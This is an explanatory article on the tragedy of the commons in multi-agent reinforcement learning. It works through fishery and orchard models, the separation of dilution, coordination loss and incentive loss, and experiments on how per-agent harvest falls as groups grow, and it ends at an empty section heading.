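# The tragedy of the commons among learning agents: why each collects less as their number grows

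## Shared resources, individual rewards and what it means to collect less

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by parties who each keep what they take but share the damage. Economists and ecologists first described it for people, such as herders on one pasture or fishing fleets in the same waters. Since 2017 computer scientists have also studied it in artificial agents that learn by trial and error. An agent alone with a renewable resource can learn to harvest it at a sustainable pace. When several agents share the resource and each is rewarded only for what it collects, they may exhaust it and each end up with far less than an equal share of what the group could have collected by harvesting sustainably.

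In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a lone agent in a simulated orchard came close to the best possible picking route. At one stage of training, a group in a larger orchard picked it clean by about the middle of each round. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) added agents one at a time to a similar game and found that the total harvest was highest with one agent.

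Ten agents sharing one orchard would each collect less than a lone agent even if all ten behaved perfectly, so selfishness may explain some of the fall in individual rewards but not all of it.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring the results of its actions. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. In the orchard, the reward is 1 for each apple the agent picks. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one round of the game, usually one or two thousand time steps long, after which the orchard returns to its starting state. Over thousands of episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that have brought more reward.

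The algorithm counts later rewards as well as the next one, at a discount. It tries to increase

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1. Perolat and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. That is enough weight on the future for patience to pay: an agent can raise R by leaving apples on the tree, provided that it will be the one to pick what grows back.

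An independent learner is an agent that learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Training a group this way is simple, but the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. An action that earned a high reward early in training may earn less later. Algorithms built for a single agent are designed for environments that don't change in this way.

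The designer of the experiment also decides whose harvest counts toward each agent's reward. Under an individual reward, each agent's reward is the amount it collects. Under a team reward, every agent receives the sum or the average of what all of them collect. The sum is the average multiplied by N, the fixed number of agents, so the same behaviour maximises both.

### What makes a resource a commons

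A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that shrinks as they use it, leaving less for others. Perolat and colleagues give fisheries, groundwater, grazing land, irrigation systems and slots in geosynchronous orbit as examples. A public good, such as clean air, is equally hard to keep people from using, but one person's use does not diminish it. The usual problem with a public good is that too few people help to provide it.

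With a renewable resource, how much agents harvest now affects how much they can harvest later. The stock is the amount present now, and regrowth is the rate at which it renews itself. Regrowth depends on the size of the stock, so a fishery with plenty of adult fish produces plenty of young. Agents can harvest up to the rate of regrowth without reducing later harvests, but harvesting more than that shrinks the stock and all later regrowth. If the stock falls below some level, regrowth may stop for good.

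Whether such a resource creates a social dilemma depends on its users' incentives. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but if all do so, they end up worse off than if all had held back. Willis and colleagues define this precisely with three conditions. In their terms, an agent cooperates when it acts for the group, for example by leaving apples to regrow, and defects when it acts for itself.

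1. The group's total is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.
2. For each agent there is at least one combination of behaviour by the others in which defecting pays it more.
3. Every agent does better when all cooperate than when all defect.

A game can look like a dilemma but fail this test, as Willis and colleagues found with a mushroom-gathering game for five agents. Some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and others reward everyone. The group's total reward was highest when one of the five agents defected, which breaks the first condition. Eating a mushroom also made more of the same kind grow, so a purely selfish agent did well to eat the kind that rewards everyone and benefit when others ate the regrowth.

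### Lloyd's fields and Hardin's pasture

The English economist William Forster Lloyd set out the logic in 1833, in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population*. A farmer who adds cattle to his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because the new animals eat what the rest of the herd would have eaten. On a common, the new animals eat food that would have gone to everybody's cattle, so the farmer bears only a small part of the loss. Lloyd wrote of a "point of saturation" beyond which no prudent man adds to his stock, and remarked that this point would move at once if a number of fully stocked fields were joined into one common. The land and the cattle would be the same, but the farmers would now share the loss caused by each added animal.

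The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay mainly about human population growth. Each herdsman in the essay considers what he would gain by adding one more animal to a shared pasture. His gain is nearly +1, because he keeps all the proceeds from selling it, but his loss is only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so do the others. Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out, and each polluter's share of the damage is less than the cost of cleaning up.

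Critics objected that real commons had rules about who could graze what, and that many had lasted for centuries. Hardin later conceded that he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons. That word fits the experiments with learning agents fairly well, since the agents start with no rules, no way to make promises and usually no way to talk to each other.

### Two test games

Much of the experimental work uses two games, played on a grid by agents that see only the part of the map around them. Both games belong to a widely used collection of test environments, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes in full.

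In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches and each apple is worth a reward of 1. At each time step, a picked apple may grow back in the same spot, with a probability that depends on how many uneaten apples lie within two squares. Agapiou and colleagues use different probabilities from those in the original game by Perolat and colleagues.

| Uneaten apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 game | Chance of regrowth per step, *Melting Pot 2.0* |
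|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.025 |

In the newer version, an empty spot with three neighbouring apples grows a new one after 40 steps on average. With one neighbouring apple, this takes 1,000 steps on average, which is half of an episode in the experiments of Willis and colleagues. With none, nothing regrows, so a patch that loses its last apple stays empty until the episode ends. A lone agent therefore has no reason to take the last apple, except just before the end, but an agent in a group may take it because another agent otherwise might. In the older version, a spot with one neighbouring apple recovers ten times as fast, so the same number of agents may ruin the orchard in one version but not in the other.

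In most versions, agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while (25 steps in the 2017 game). Some maps put the apples in rooms with either one entrance, which a single agent can guard, or two, which need two agents to guard them.

Clean Up turns the problem round. Seven agents collect apples in an orchard, again for a reward of 1 each, but the apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up without anyone's help. In the version by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, and after that there is an even chance at each step that another square becomes polluted. An agent can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to do the job, and it earns nothing while it works. The chance that an apple grows is

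P = α × (D − d) / (D − F), kept between 0 and α

where d is the polluted share of the river, α the highest growth rate, D the share of pollution at which growth stops, and F the share at which growth is at its best. (Guo and colleagues write the formula in an equivalent form but describe the two thresholds the wrong way round, which would make apples thrive beside a filthy river.) Willis and colleagues put D at 40 percent. If F is zero, a river that is 10 percent polluted gives three quarters of the full growth rate.

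In Commons Harvest, an agent helps the group by leaving apples unpicked, while in Clean Up it helps by cleaning the river, which earns no reward in itself. The clean river is a public good, but the apples that depend on it are still a common-pool resource.

### Dilution, coordination loss and incentive loss

The total harvest is the combined amount the agents collect in an episode, and the per-agent harvest is that total divided by the number of agents, N. The per-agent harvest can fall for three separate reasons as agents join.

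Dilution is the drop in what each agent collects that comes only from dividing the best possible total among more agents. If an orchard can yield 1,000 apples however many pickers it has, ten perfect pickers get 100 each and twenty get 50. No picker has done anything wrong, and changing the rewards would not increase the average share.

Coordination loss is the part of the best possible total that agents fail to collect even when they all share one goal. Agents block each other, walk to the same apple, or overharvest a patch because each misjudged what the others would do. The term also covers losses from imperfect learning. An agent rewarded with the whole group's harvest has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and may learn to do very little.

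Incentive loss is the further loss that appears when the same agents in the same orchard receive individual rewards instead of a team reward.

These reasons fit into one equation. Let the best total be the most that N perfectly coordinated agents could collect, the team-reward total what N trained agents collect under a team reward, and the individual-reward total what the same kind of agents collect under individual rewards. Then, for agents with individual rewards,

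per-agent harvest = (best total / N) × (team-reward total / best total) × (individual-reward total / team-reward total)

The equation holds for any numbers because its terms cancel. It is useful because each factor isolates one of the reasons. Some invented figures show how it works.

| | Best total | Team-reward total | Individual-reward total | Per-agent harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
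| Ten agents, orchard A | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20 |
| Ten agents, orchard B | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

A lone agent has no incentive loss, because individual and team rewards are the same for it. In orchard A, the total harvest is 100 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 20. Each agent collects a fiftieth of what the lone agent did, with a factor of 10 from dilution, 1.25 from coordination loss and 4 from incentive loss. In orchard B, the total is 100 × 0.2 × 1 = 20, so the harvest per agent falls just as far. A team reward would quadruple the harvest in orchard A but would not help in orchard B, where the problem is that the agents cannot work together.

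Only the incentive factor is the tragedy of the commons. Lloyd's farmers and Hardin's herdsmen do badly because each bears only a fraction of the harm done by what he takes. Comparing the two rewards reveals this effect. A falling total harvest suggests a tragedy more strongly than a falling harvest per agent, but neither proves one, since both fall in orchard B without a tragedy.

A rising total doesn't prove that the agents are doing as well as they could, either. In the standard Clean Up game, the river gets dirty faster than one agent can clean it, so a newcomer may raise the highest possible total by more than its own share. Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of agents to keep the incentives comparable, and the total harvest then rose steadily as agents joined. They point out that the agents may still have been cleaning too little.

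The coordination loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the exact best total for a game like Commons Harvest. That total is at least what the group's best single member can collect alone, since the others can stand aside. Willis and colleagues make this point about their own seven agents, which even with an effective team reward would have done better if one well-trained picker had worked the orchard while the others waited in an empty corner. If the true best total is higher than this minimum, using the minimum understates the coordination loss. The incentive factor does not depend on this estimate, since both of its totals come from experiments.

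Using a team reward for comparison has a different weakness, because it changes what an agent is rewarded for and also makes the reward harder to learn from. When Guo and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm under both rewards, the team reward usually produced the larger harvest, but in Clean Up a mixture of individual and shared reward did even better. The team-reward total can therefore fall short of what agents with a common goal could learn to collect. When it does, the equation counts part of the incentive loss as coordination loss, so if an incentive factor of 0.25 is wrong, it probably understates the tragedy.

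When agents can fire a beam at each other, the incentive factor may also include apples they missed while fighting. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map, which helps show whether agents collected less because they had depleted the apples or because they had left them unpicked.

Published scores need some care because papers measure a group's reward differently. Agapiou and colleagues use the average reward per agent, which includes dilution, while Willis and colleagues plot the total, which does not. If the number of agents doubles, a drop in the total from 100 to 50 is a real loss, but the same drop in the average may only mean that the same total is split among twice as many agents.

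## Why each agent has less reason to hold back in a larger group

Hardin's herdsman keeps his whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage. If N agents use a resource equally, each bears about 1/N of the damage it does, so an agent in a group of ten bears about a tenth. Adding agents therefore gives each one less reason to hold back, even if none becomes greedier.

A herdsman will not necessarily keep adding to his herd "without limit", although Hardin concluded that he must. As the pasture gets worse, an extra animal earns its owner less, and at some point even a tenth of the damage outweighs the gain. A simple model of a fishery shows where that point lies.

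### Effort, stock and long-run catch

Suppose N agents fish in the same waters. Agent i chooses a level of effort eᵢ, such as the hours it fishes each week, and keeps to it. E is the total effort of all the agents. In the long run, agent i catches

eᵢ(1 − E/K)

where K is the total effort at which the stock dies out. The factor in brackets is the catch per unit of effort. It is close to 1 when hardly anyone fishes and falls in a straight line to 0 as total effort approaches K.

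Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki derive this form from a standard model of fish populations. A stock of size x grows by Rx(1 − x/M) a year, where R is the growth rate of a small stock and M is the largest stock the waters can support. Fishing with effort E removes qEx a year, where q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The stock settles where growth equals catch, at x = M(1 − qE/R), so the yearly catch is qME(1 − qE/R). If we write K for R/q and count fish in units of qM, the total catch is E(1 − E/K).

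The total catch is a parabola when plotted against effort. A manual from the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, describes this curve as the long-term production function of the fishery. The catch rises with effort until E reaches K/2, where it peaks at K/4, and then falls. With K = 100, the group gets its largest catch, 25, by putting in 50 units of effort.

### Where self-interested agents stop

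Suppose ten agents each put in 5 units of effort and catch 2.5, which is the best they can do together. If one raises its effort to 6, the catch per unit falls from 0.5 to 0.49, so that agent catches 6 × 0.49 = 2.94, a gain of 0.44. The other nine lose 0.05 each, or 0.45 in total, so the group loses 0.01. If there are two agents at 25 units each, one that adds a unit gains only 0.24, and the other loses 0.25. A lone agent that goes from 50 to 51 units loses 0.01.

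To find where the agents stop, let T be the total effort of everyone except agent i. Its catch is then e(1 − (T + e)/K), which is highest when e = (K − T)/2. If every agent is at its own best level, the group is in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent can gain by changing its own. Identical agents all choose the same effort, so T = (N − 1)e, and solving for e gives

effort per agent = K/(N + 1)

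catch per agent = K/(N + 1)²

total catch = NK/(N + 1)²

Dividing the total catch by the best total, K/4, gives the efficiency ratio:

efficiency = 4N/(N + 1)²

With K = 100, the results are:

| Agents | Total effort | Total catch | Catch per agent | Equal split of the best total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.56 |
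| 10 | 90.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

Each of the ten agents catches about a thirtieth of what the lone agent did. Dilution accounts for a factor of 10, since even a perfectly run group would catch only 2.5 per member. The remaining factor of 3 is incentive loss. There is no coordination loss, because agents trying to maximize the total catch would succeed.

Dilution reduces each agent's catch more than overharvesting does at every group size above one, even though this is a nearly pure tragedy of the commons. In large groups, both effects grow with N. The efficiency ratio is then roughly 4/N, so doubling the number of agents halves the equal share and also roughly halves the fraction of that share each agent gets. The catch per agent therefore falls as 1/N², instead of the 1/N that dilution alone would produce.

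Each agent bears only 1/N of the loss that its extra effort causes. One more unit of effort catches 1 − E/K and reduces the catch from existing effort by about E/K. The group does best to stop when these are equal, at E = K/2, but each agent continues until its gain falls to its own share of the loss, E/(KN). Under a team reward, each agent would count the whole loss, and the group would stop at K/2 whatever its size. If agents shared only part of their rewards, they would stop somewhere between K/2 and the level they reach without sharing.

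The agents overfish even though they care only about the long-run catch, so impatience isn't the cause. One agent can't fix this alone. If one of the ten cuts its effort from 9.1 to the 5 units that would be best for the group, its catch drops by about 20 percent, while each of the others catches 45 percent more.

*A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, a set of George Mason University lecture slides based on a standard textbook, applies the same arithmetic to computer users who share a network link. Each of n users picks a share x of the capacity and gets a benefit of x times the fraction of the link left free. In equilibrium, everyone takes 1/(n + 1) and gets 1/(n + 1)², so the total benefit is about 1/n. If everyone took 1/(2n) instead, the total would be 1/4 for any n.

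### Gordon's fishery without a surplus

Fishing also has costs, and the economics of the commons began with them. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here is the value of the catch minus the cost of catching it, and that cost includes what the crews and boats could have earned elsewhere.

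In 1951, Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island and found that lobster catches had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). His explanation was that a fisherman deciding whether to join looks at the average catch, since he can expect to catch that much himself. The fisherman ignores that the total catch will rise by less than this, because others would have caught some of his fish. Newcomers keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, leaving no one a surplus.

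This is what the static model gives for a very large group. If each unit of effort costs c units of fish, an agent's equilibrium effort becomes K(1 − c)/(N + 1), and its surplus becomes K(1 − c)²/(N + 1)². With K = 100 and c = 0.2:

| Agents | Total effort | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 72.7 | 19.8 | 14.5 | 5.3 |
| Very many | 80 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

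The total catch falls by only a third, but the surplus disappears, and its efficiency ratio is still 4N/(N + 1)². An experiment that counts what agents harvest will therefore show a much smaller loss than one that counts what they have left after costs. In Commons Harvest, picking an apple takes an agent only time, so the version without costs is the closer match, and the full loss appears in the harvest itself. A charge on effort would act like a higher c, except that the group could keep the money.

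Parent and colleagues show that in Gordon's model more effort always brought in more fish, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Gordon's result was therefore about wasted effort. In 1957 the biologist Milner Schaefer added the growth of the fish population, which made the total catch a parabola that rises and then falls as effort increases. The falling total in the first table depends on that addition.

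Later work has also softened the claim that open access destroys the entire surplus. Early models assumed identical users, according to *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, while later theory and observation found that some rents persist. Rents can persist when users differ, because a boat with lower costs still makes a profit even though the last boat to join may only break even.

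### Gros on catastrophic poverty

Gros (2023), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, worked out what happens to such a mixed group as it grows. Investor i puts an amount xᵢ into the commons at a cost of cᵢ per unit and earns

xᵢ(exp(−X) − cᵢ)

where X is the total investment. The return per unit, exp(−X), starts at 1 and shrinks as investment rises. Call its value in equilibrium m. An investor whose costs exceed m can't make a profit and leaves. Each of the others invests 1 − cᵢ/m and earns m(1 − cᵢ/m)².

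An investor's profit is the amount invested times the profit on each unit, and for an investor with average costs, both shrink as the group grows. The amount invested falls roughly as 1/N, because total investment levels off and more investors divide it. The profit on each unit also falls roughly as 1/N, because the return drops towards the average cost. The investor's profit therefore falls as 1/N², which Gros calls "catastrophic poverty". If the investors cooperated, each one's profit would fall only as 1/N, because more investors would share the same total profit.

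In one of Gros's numerical examples, the investors' costs rise from 0.15 in steps of 0.002, and eighteen of them can stay in business. Together they earn 0.040, which is 17 percent of the 0.231 they would earn if they each invested an equal share of the best total investment. In the fishery model, the figure for a group of that size is 20 percent. A lone investor with a cost of 0.15 earns 0.243, about a hundred times as much as the average member of the group of eighteen.

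The loss can fall unevenly across investors, which an average doesn't show. Gros added one investor with a cost of only 0.1, and fifteen of the others remained in business. The newcomer earned 0.035, while the other fifteen together earned 0.027. Gros calls such investors oligarchs. Their profits need not shrink as the group grows, but there can only be a few of them.

The 1/N² rule is the textbook result for identical users and a return that falls in a straight line. Gros proved that it also holds for typical members of a mixed group, and for any return that falls steadily as total investment rises, provided that average costs stay above zero. The rule does not hold when there are strong economies of scale. If costs per unit drop steeply as an investor grows, a newcomer can't profit from a small investment, which protects existing investors from competition and keeps the group small.

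Without costs, the way returns decline as investment rises matters far more. In Gros's exponential model, each agent then invests 1 regardless of the group's size, and ten agents get only about 0.1 percent of the best total, compared with 33 percent in the fishery. Gros also considered a return of 1/(1 + X)^β, which falls more slowly at high levels of investment. If harvesting is free, total investment comes to N/(β − N) as long as N is smaller than β. Once the group reaches β members, investment has no limit, and Hardin's herdsmen would keep adding animals to such a pasture indefinitely. The fishery's efficiency ratio therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't predict the outcome in an orchard whose apples grow back by different rules.

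### When the argument fails

Selfishness reduces the group's total catch only if the agents can put in enough effort between them. Suppose that each can manage at most 5 units of effort, with K still at 100. Up to ten agents can then work at full effort without taking the total past 50, so the group loses nothing from their selfishness. The catch per agent still falls, from 4.75 for one agent to 2.5 for ten, but the total catch keeps rising until the eleventh agent joins.

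Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar boundary in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Groups of four language-model agents drew on a shared energy reserve, and each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity running. They preserved the reserve as long as their combined demand did not exceed its maximum renewal rate. When demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate, they ran the reserve down, although they could have preserved it by requesting less.

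Overharvesting also does no lasting harm if tomorrow's supply doesn't depend on what is left today. Ten households that share a spring yielding 100 litres a day can take only 100 litres between them, and the same amount arrives the next day. Adding households then reduces each one's share only through dilution, because more of them divide the same total. But a resource can renew itself fully and still be a commons. The network link's capacity is available again a moment later, yet its users still lose most of its value by crowding each other.

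Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997), in *Governing a Groundwater Commons*, separate three ways people who pump from the same aquifer harm each other. Each person pumps early because using the water is the only way to claim it. Each person's pumping also lowers the water table, which makes pumping more expensive for everyone. Finally, wells too close together interfere with each other directly. A constant supply would remove the second problem, but people might still race for the water and get in each other's way.

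Exclusion works more reliably because it reduces N. If ten agents split the fishery into ten ponds, each with K = 10, every agent is alone in its pond and catches 2.5 instead of 0.8. Each pond is like Lloyd's enclosed field, and an agent that guards the only entrance to a room of apples is in much the same position.

Limiting the number of users helps less if those who remain still share the resource. With eight users, the efficiency ratio is only 0.40. Gardner and colleagues report that in earlier laboratory experiments, limiting access to eight people did not prevent a heavy loss of rent or a high risk of destroying the resource. They also cite a study of oil fields in which firms cooperated voluntarily only when there were fewer than five of them. Groups of ten to twelve did so only when state law forced them, and the hundreds of firms in the East Texas fields apparently lost the entire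 surplus. The static model has no such break, because efficiency falls gradually, from 0.64 with four users to 0.56 with five. The break probably has more to do with how hard it is for a larger group to reach and keep an agreement.

Agreements become possible when the same agents meet again and again and can respond to what the others did. Suppose that the ten agents play the fishery in rounds, each long enough for the stock to settle. Everyone puts in 5 units for as long as everyone else does. If anyone takes more, they all go back to the selfish equilibrium for good. An agent that breaks the agreement does best by raising its effort to 27.5, which brings it 7.6 in that round instead of 2.5, but it then gets only 0.8 in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if the agent values the next round at 75 percent or more of the current one. In general, the discount factor from one round to the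 next must be at least

γ = (N + 1)²/(N² + 6N + 1)

which is 0.53 for two agents, 0.64 for five and 0.93 for fifty. So repetition can rescue the group, but a larger group needs more patience. It may also need more than learning agents usually have. At the discount that Perolat and colleagues used, 0.37 over 100 steps, even two agents would be too impatient for this agreement if the stock took that long to settle.

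The agreement is also only one possible outcome, since overfishing in every round remains an equilibrium, and people don't reliably find the better one. In the experiments in *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, participants could destroy the resource by overusing it. One version of the game had a completely safe equilibrium that would have given them almost the best possible return, but they failed to settle on it. According to Mestelman, Schott and Zhang (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, a major thesis of the laboratory research is that communication may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently, even when their promises aren't binding.

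The learning agents in the orchard usually can't make such promises. Their view is limited, so they may not notice that another agent has taken too much, or know which one did. Punishing that agent by overharvesting would also hurt all the others. Agents can punish more precisely with the beam, but this deters overharvesting only if they use it on the agents that overharvest, and if those agents learn to connect the punishment with what they took.

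## How many agents a regrowing resource can bear

The static fishery model assumes that each agent's effort is fixed permanently and compares the resulting long-run catches. Learning agents choose their effort again at every step, and the stock they leave determines how much they can catch later. Whether adding agents only shrinks the stock or wipes it out depends on how fast a small stock can recover.

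### The Great Fish War

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two participants, such as countries in dispute over fishing rights, that harvest the same fish population year after year. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the solution for any number of participants, N. The stock changes by the rule

next stock = (stock − total catch)^a

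where a is a number between 0 and 1. The units are such that an unfished stock settles at 1. With a = 0.5, a group that leaves 0.25 in the water finds 0.5 there the next year. An agent's reward is the logarithm of its catch, so going from one fish to two is worth as much as going from ten to twenty. Each year's reward counts for b times the previous year's, where b is the discount factor.

Suppose that every agent always catches some fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1 percent larger this year, each agent's catch is also 1 percent larger. Next year's stock and catch are then larger by a percent, those of the year after by a² percent, and so on. With discounting, the whole series is worth

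1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab)

times as much as a 1 percent rise in a single year's catch. An agent therefore chooses its catch to maximise

ln(catch) + (ab/(1 − ab)) × ln(what is left)

where "what is left" is the stock after everyone has fished. The best choice is to catch (1 − ab)/ab times what is left. All N agents do this, and their catches plus the remainder must add up to the stock, which gives

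share each agent catches = (1 − ab)/(ab + N(1 − ab))

share left in the water = ab/(ab + N(1 − ab))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, each agent catches 1.22 times what is left. A lone agent leaves 45 percent of the stock, but ten agents leave less than 8 percent. The stock then settles at the share left raised to the power a/(1 − a), which for a = 0.5 is simply the share left. (*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* includes a remark that the stock tends to zero, but its own equations lead to this positive level.)

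| Agents | Share of stock caught each year | Steady stock | Total catch | Catch per agent | Total catch as share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 99% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 82% |
| 5 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.121 | 0.024 | 48% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 28% |

The agents in this model look ahead and know exactly how the stock grows. They still overfish, because when one agent leaves fish in the water, the others catch part of what those fish grow into. The others catch 35 percent of any extra stock the next year when there are two agents in total, and 83 percent when there are ten.

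Impatience explains only a little of the loss. If b is almost 1 and a is still 0.5, the steady total catch becomes N/(N + 1)², which is the static model's formula with K = 1. Ten agents this patient would get 33 percent of the best total, compared with 28 percent at the original b. If agents with the original b maximised the sum of their rewards, they would catch 55 percent of the stock each year however many of them there were, and the steady total catch would stay at 0.248.

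The catch also takes time to reach its steady level. Suppose a lone agent has been fishing at its own pace, with the stock at 0.45, and nine others join. In the first year the ten agents catch a total of 0.42, more than the 0.25 the lone agent was catching. In the second year they catch 0.17, and in the third 0.11. A short experiment on a full stock can therefore show the total harvest rising with the number of agents, even though a large group would do badly over a longer period.

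When some of the agents cooperate, the group fishes as if it had fewer members. Rettieva's *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems* reviews an N-player fish war in which a coalition that maximises its members' combined reward catches only as much as one independent agent. If nine of ten agents form a coalition, the steady total catch rises from 0.070 to 0.206, the same as with two independent agents. The agent that stayed out catches half of that, and each of the nine gets 0.011, up from 0.007. But any of the nine could raise its own steady catch to 0.056 by leaving. Rettieva also found, in a related model with two connected fishing areas, that members had a reason to leave every coalition of two or more when all agents chose at the same time.

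These agents respond only to the current stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, also let participants respond to each other's past actions, and worked out when this can support an outcome in which no one can do better without making someone else worse off. So the figures in the table describe one equilibrium of the fish war, and better ones may exist for agents that can observe and remember each other's catches.

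The stock in this model never runs out, however many agents join. A remainder of 0.0001 grows to 0.01 in a year, a hundredfold increase that no real fish population can match, and a smaller remainder would grow by an even larger factor.

### When full effort destroys the stock

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, used a fishery in which a small stock can grow only so fast. At each step, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If E is the total effort and S the level at which an unfished stock settles, the group catches

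catch = stock × E/(2S)

unless this is more than the whole stock, in which case it catches everything. (The formula applies while the stock is below 2S, which was always true in their experiments.) If x is what remains, then

next stock = x × e^(r(1 − x/S))

where r is the growth rate. A remainder equal to S stays the same size. A very small remainder multiplies by almost e^r, which is 2.72 when r = 1, and never by more.

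Danassis and colleagues then asked what happens if all N agents fish at full effort at every step, as agents that cared only about the current catch would do. The group then takes a share N/(2S) of the stock each time. To survive, a small stock must more than replace this loss, so (1 − N/(2S)) × e^r has to be greater than 1. Rearranging gives the limit of sustainable harvesting:

S > e^r N/(2(e^r − 1))

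The group takes everything in a single step, the limit of immediate depletion, if

S ≤ N/2

For a fishery with S = 10 and r = 1, the equations give these long-run results at full effort:

| Agents | Share of stock caught each step | Steady stock | Total catch per step | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25% | 9.5 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 45% | 7.3 | 3.3 | 0.37 |
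| 11 | 55% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 60% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 13 to 19 | 65% to 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to nine agents can fish at full effort, and each one added still increases the total catch. A tenth reduces it, a twelfth cuts each agent's catch by more than half, and a thirteenth eventually depletes the stock. With thirteen agents, a stock that starts at 10 takes about 190 steps to fall below 0.0001, the level at which Danassis and colleagues counted it as depleted. With nineteen agents, it takes six steps.

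This fishery can therefore support at most twelve agents at full effort, but a larger group could use it safely if each agent fished less. Twenty agents each working at 43 percent effort would together catch 3.3 per step indefinitely, the most the stock can sustain.

### Training groups of 2 to 64 agents

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 independent learners in this fishery. Each agent trained its own small neural network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. An agent's reward was its catch, with nothing deducted for fishing. An episode lasted 500 steps or until the stock was depleted, and training ran for up to 5,000 episodes. The published results are averages over eight repeats of each experiment.

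An agent's only inputs were its own last effort, its own last catch and, in some runs, a signal that carried no information about the fishery. It did not observe the stock or how many others were fishing. But catch divided by effort is proportional to the stock, so an agent could in principle work out how full the fishery had been one step earlier.

The researchers made the fishery proportionally larger for larger groups. They set S to 0.79 × M × N, where N is the number of agents and a higher M makes fish more plentiful. At M = 1 the fishery is exactly at the limit of sustainable harvesting, and above that even full effort by everyone can't destroy it. At M = 0.63 or less, full effort by everyone empties it in one step. For a given M, the amount of resource per agent is the same in a group of 64 as in a pair, so a fall in the harvest per agent has to come from incentives, coordination or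 learning rather than from having fewer fish per agent to start with.

The harvest per agent fell anyway. In the table, a fishery "lasts" if its episodes averaged at least 475 of the 500 steps. The harvests are for M = 0.9, where a perfectly managed fishery would yield about 118 per agent regardless of group size.

| Agents | Lowest M that lasts, no signal | Lowest M that lasts, with signal | Harvest per agent, no signal | Harvest per agent, with signal |
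|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 98.7 | 103.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 79.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 19.9 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 23.7 |

Without the signal, a pair of agents came within about 16 percent of the best possible harvest, while each of 64 agents got little more than 1 percent of it. Groups of up to 16 kept the stock alive with much less than the safe amount of resource per agent. Groups of 32 and 64 kept it alive only at M = 1 and above, where the stock was almost impossible to exhaust. At M = 0.9, the 64 agents emptied the fishery after 53 steps on average.

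At M = 1.1, depletion is impossible, so overfishing affects only the size of the catch. Agents in pairs collected an average of 126 each, out of a possible 144 or so. In groups of 8 to 64 without the signal, the average was between 82 and 84, close to the 87 each agent would have collected if everyone had fished at full effort throughout. These agents had apparently learned to hold back very little or not at all. The catch was split almost equally in every group, so the averages are close to what individual agents collected.

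### Taking turns by a common signal

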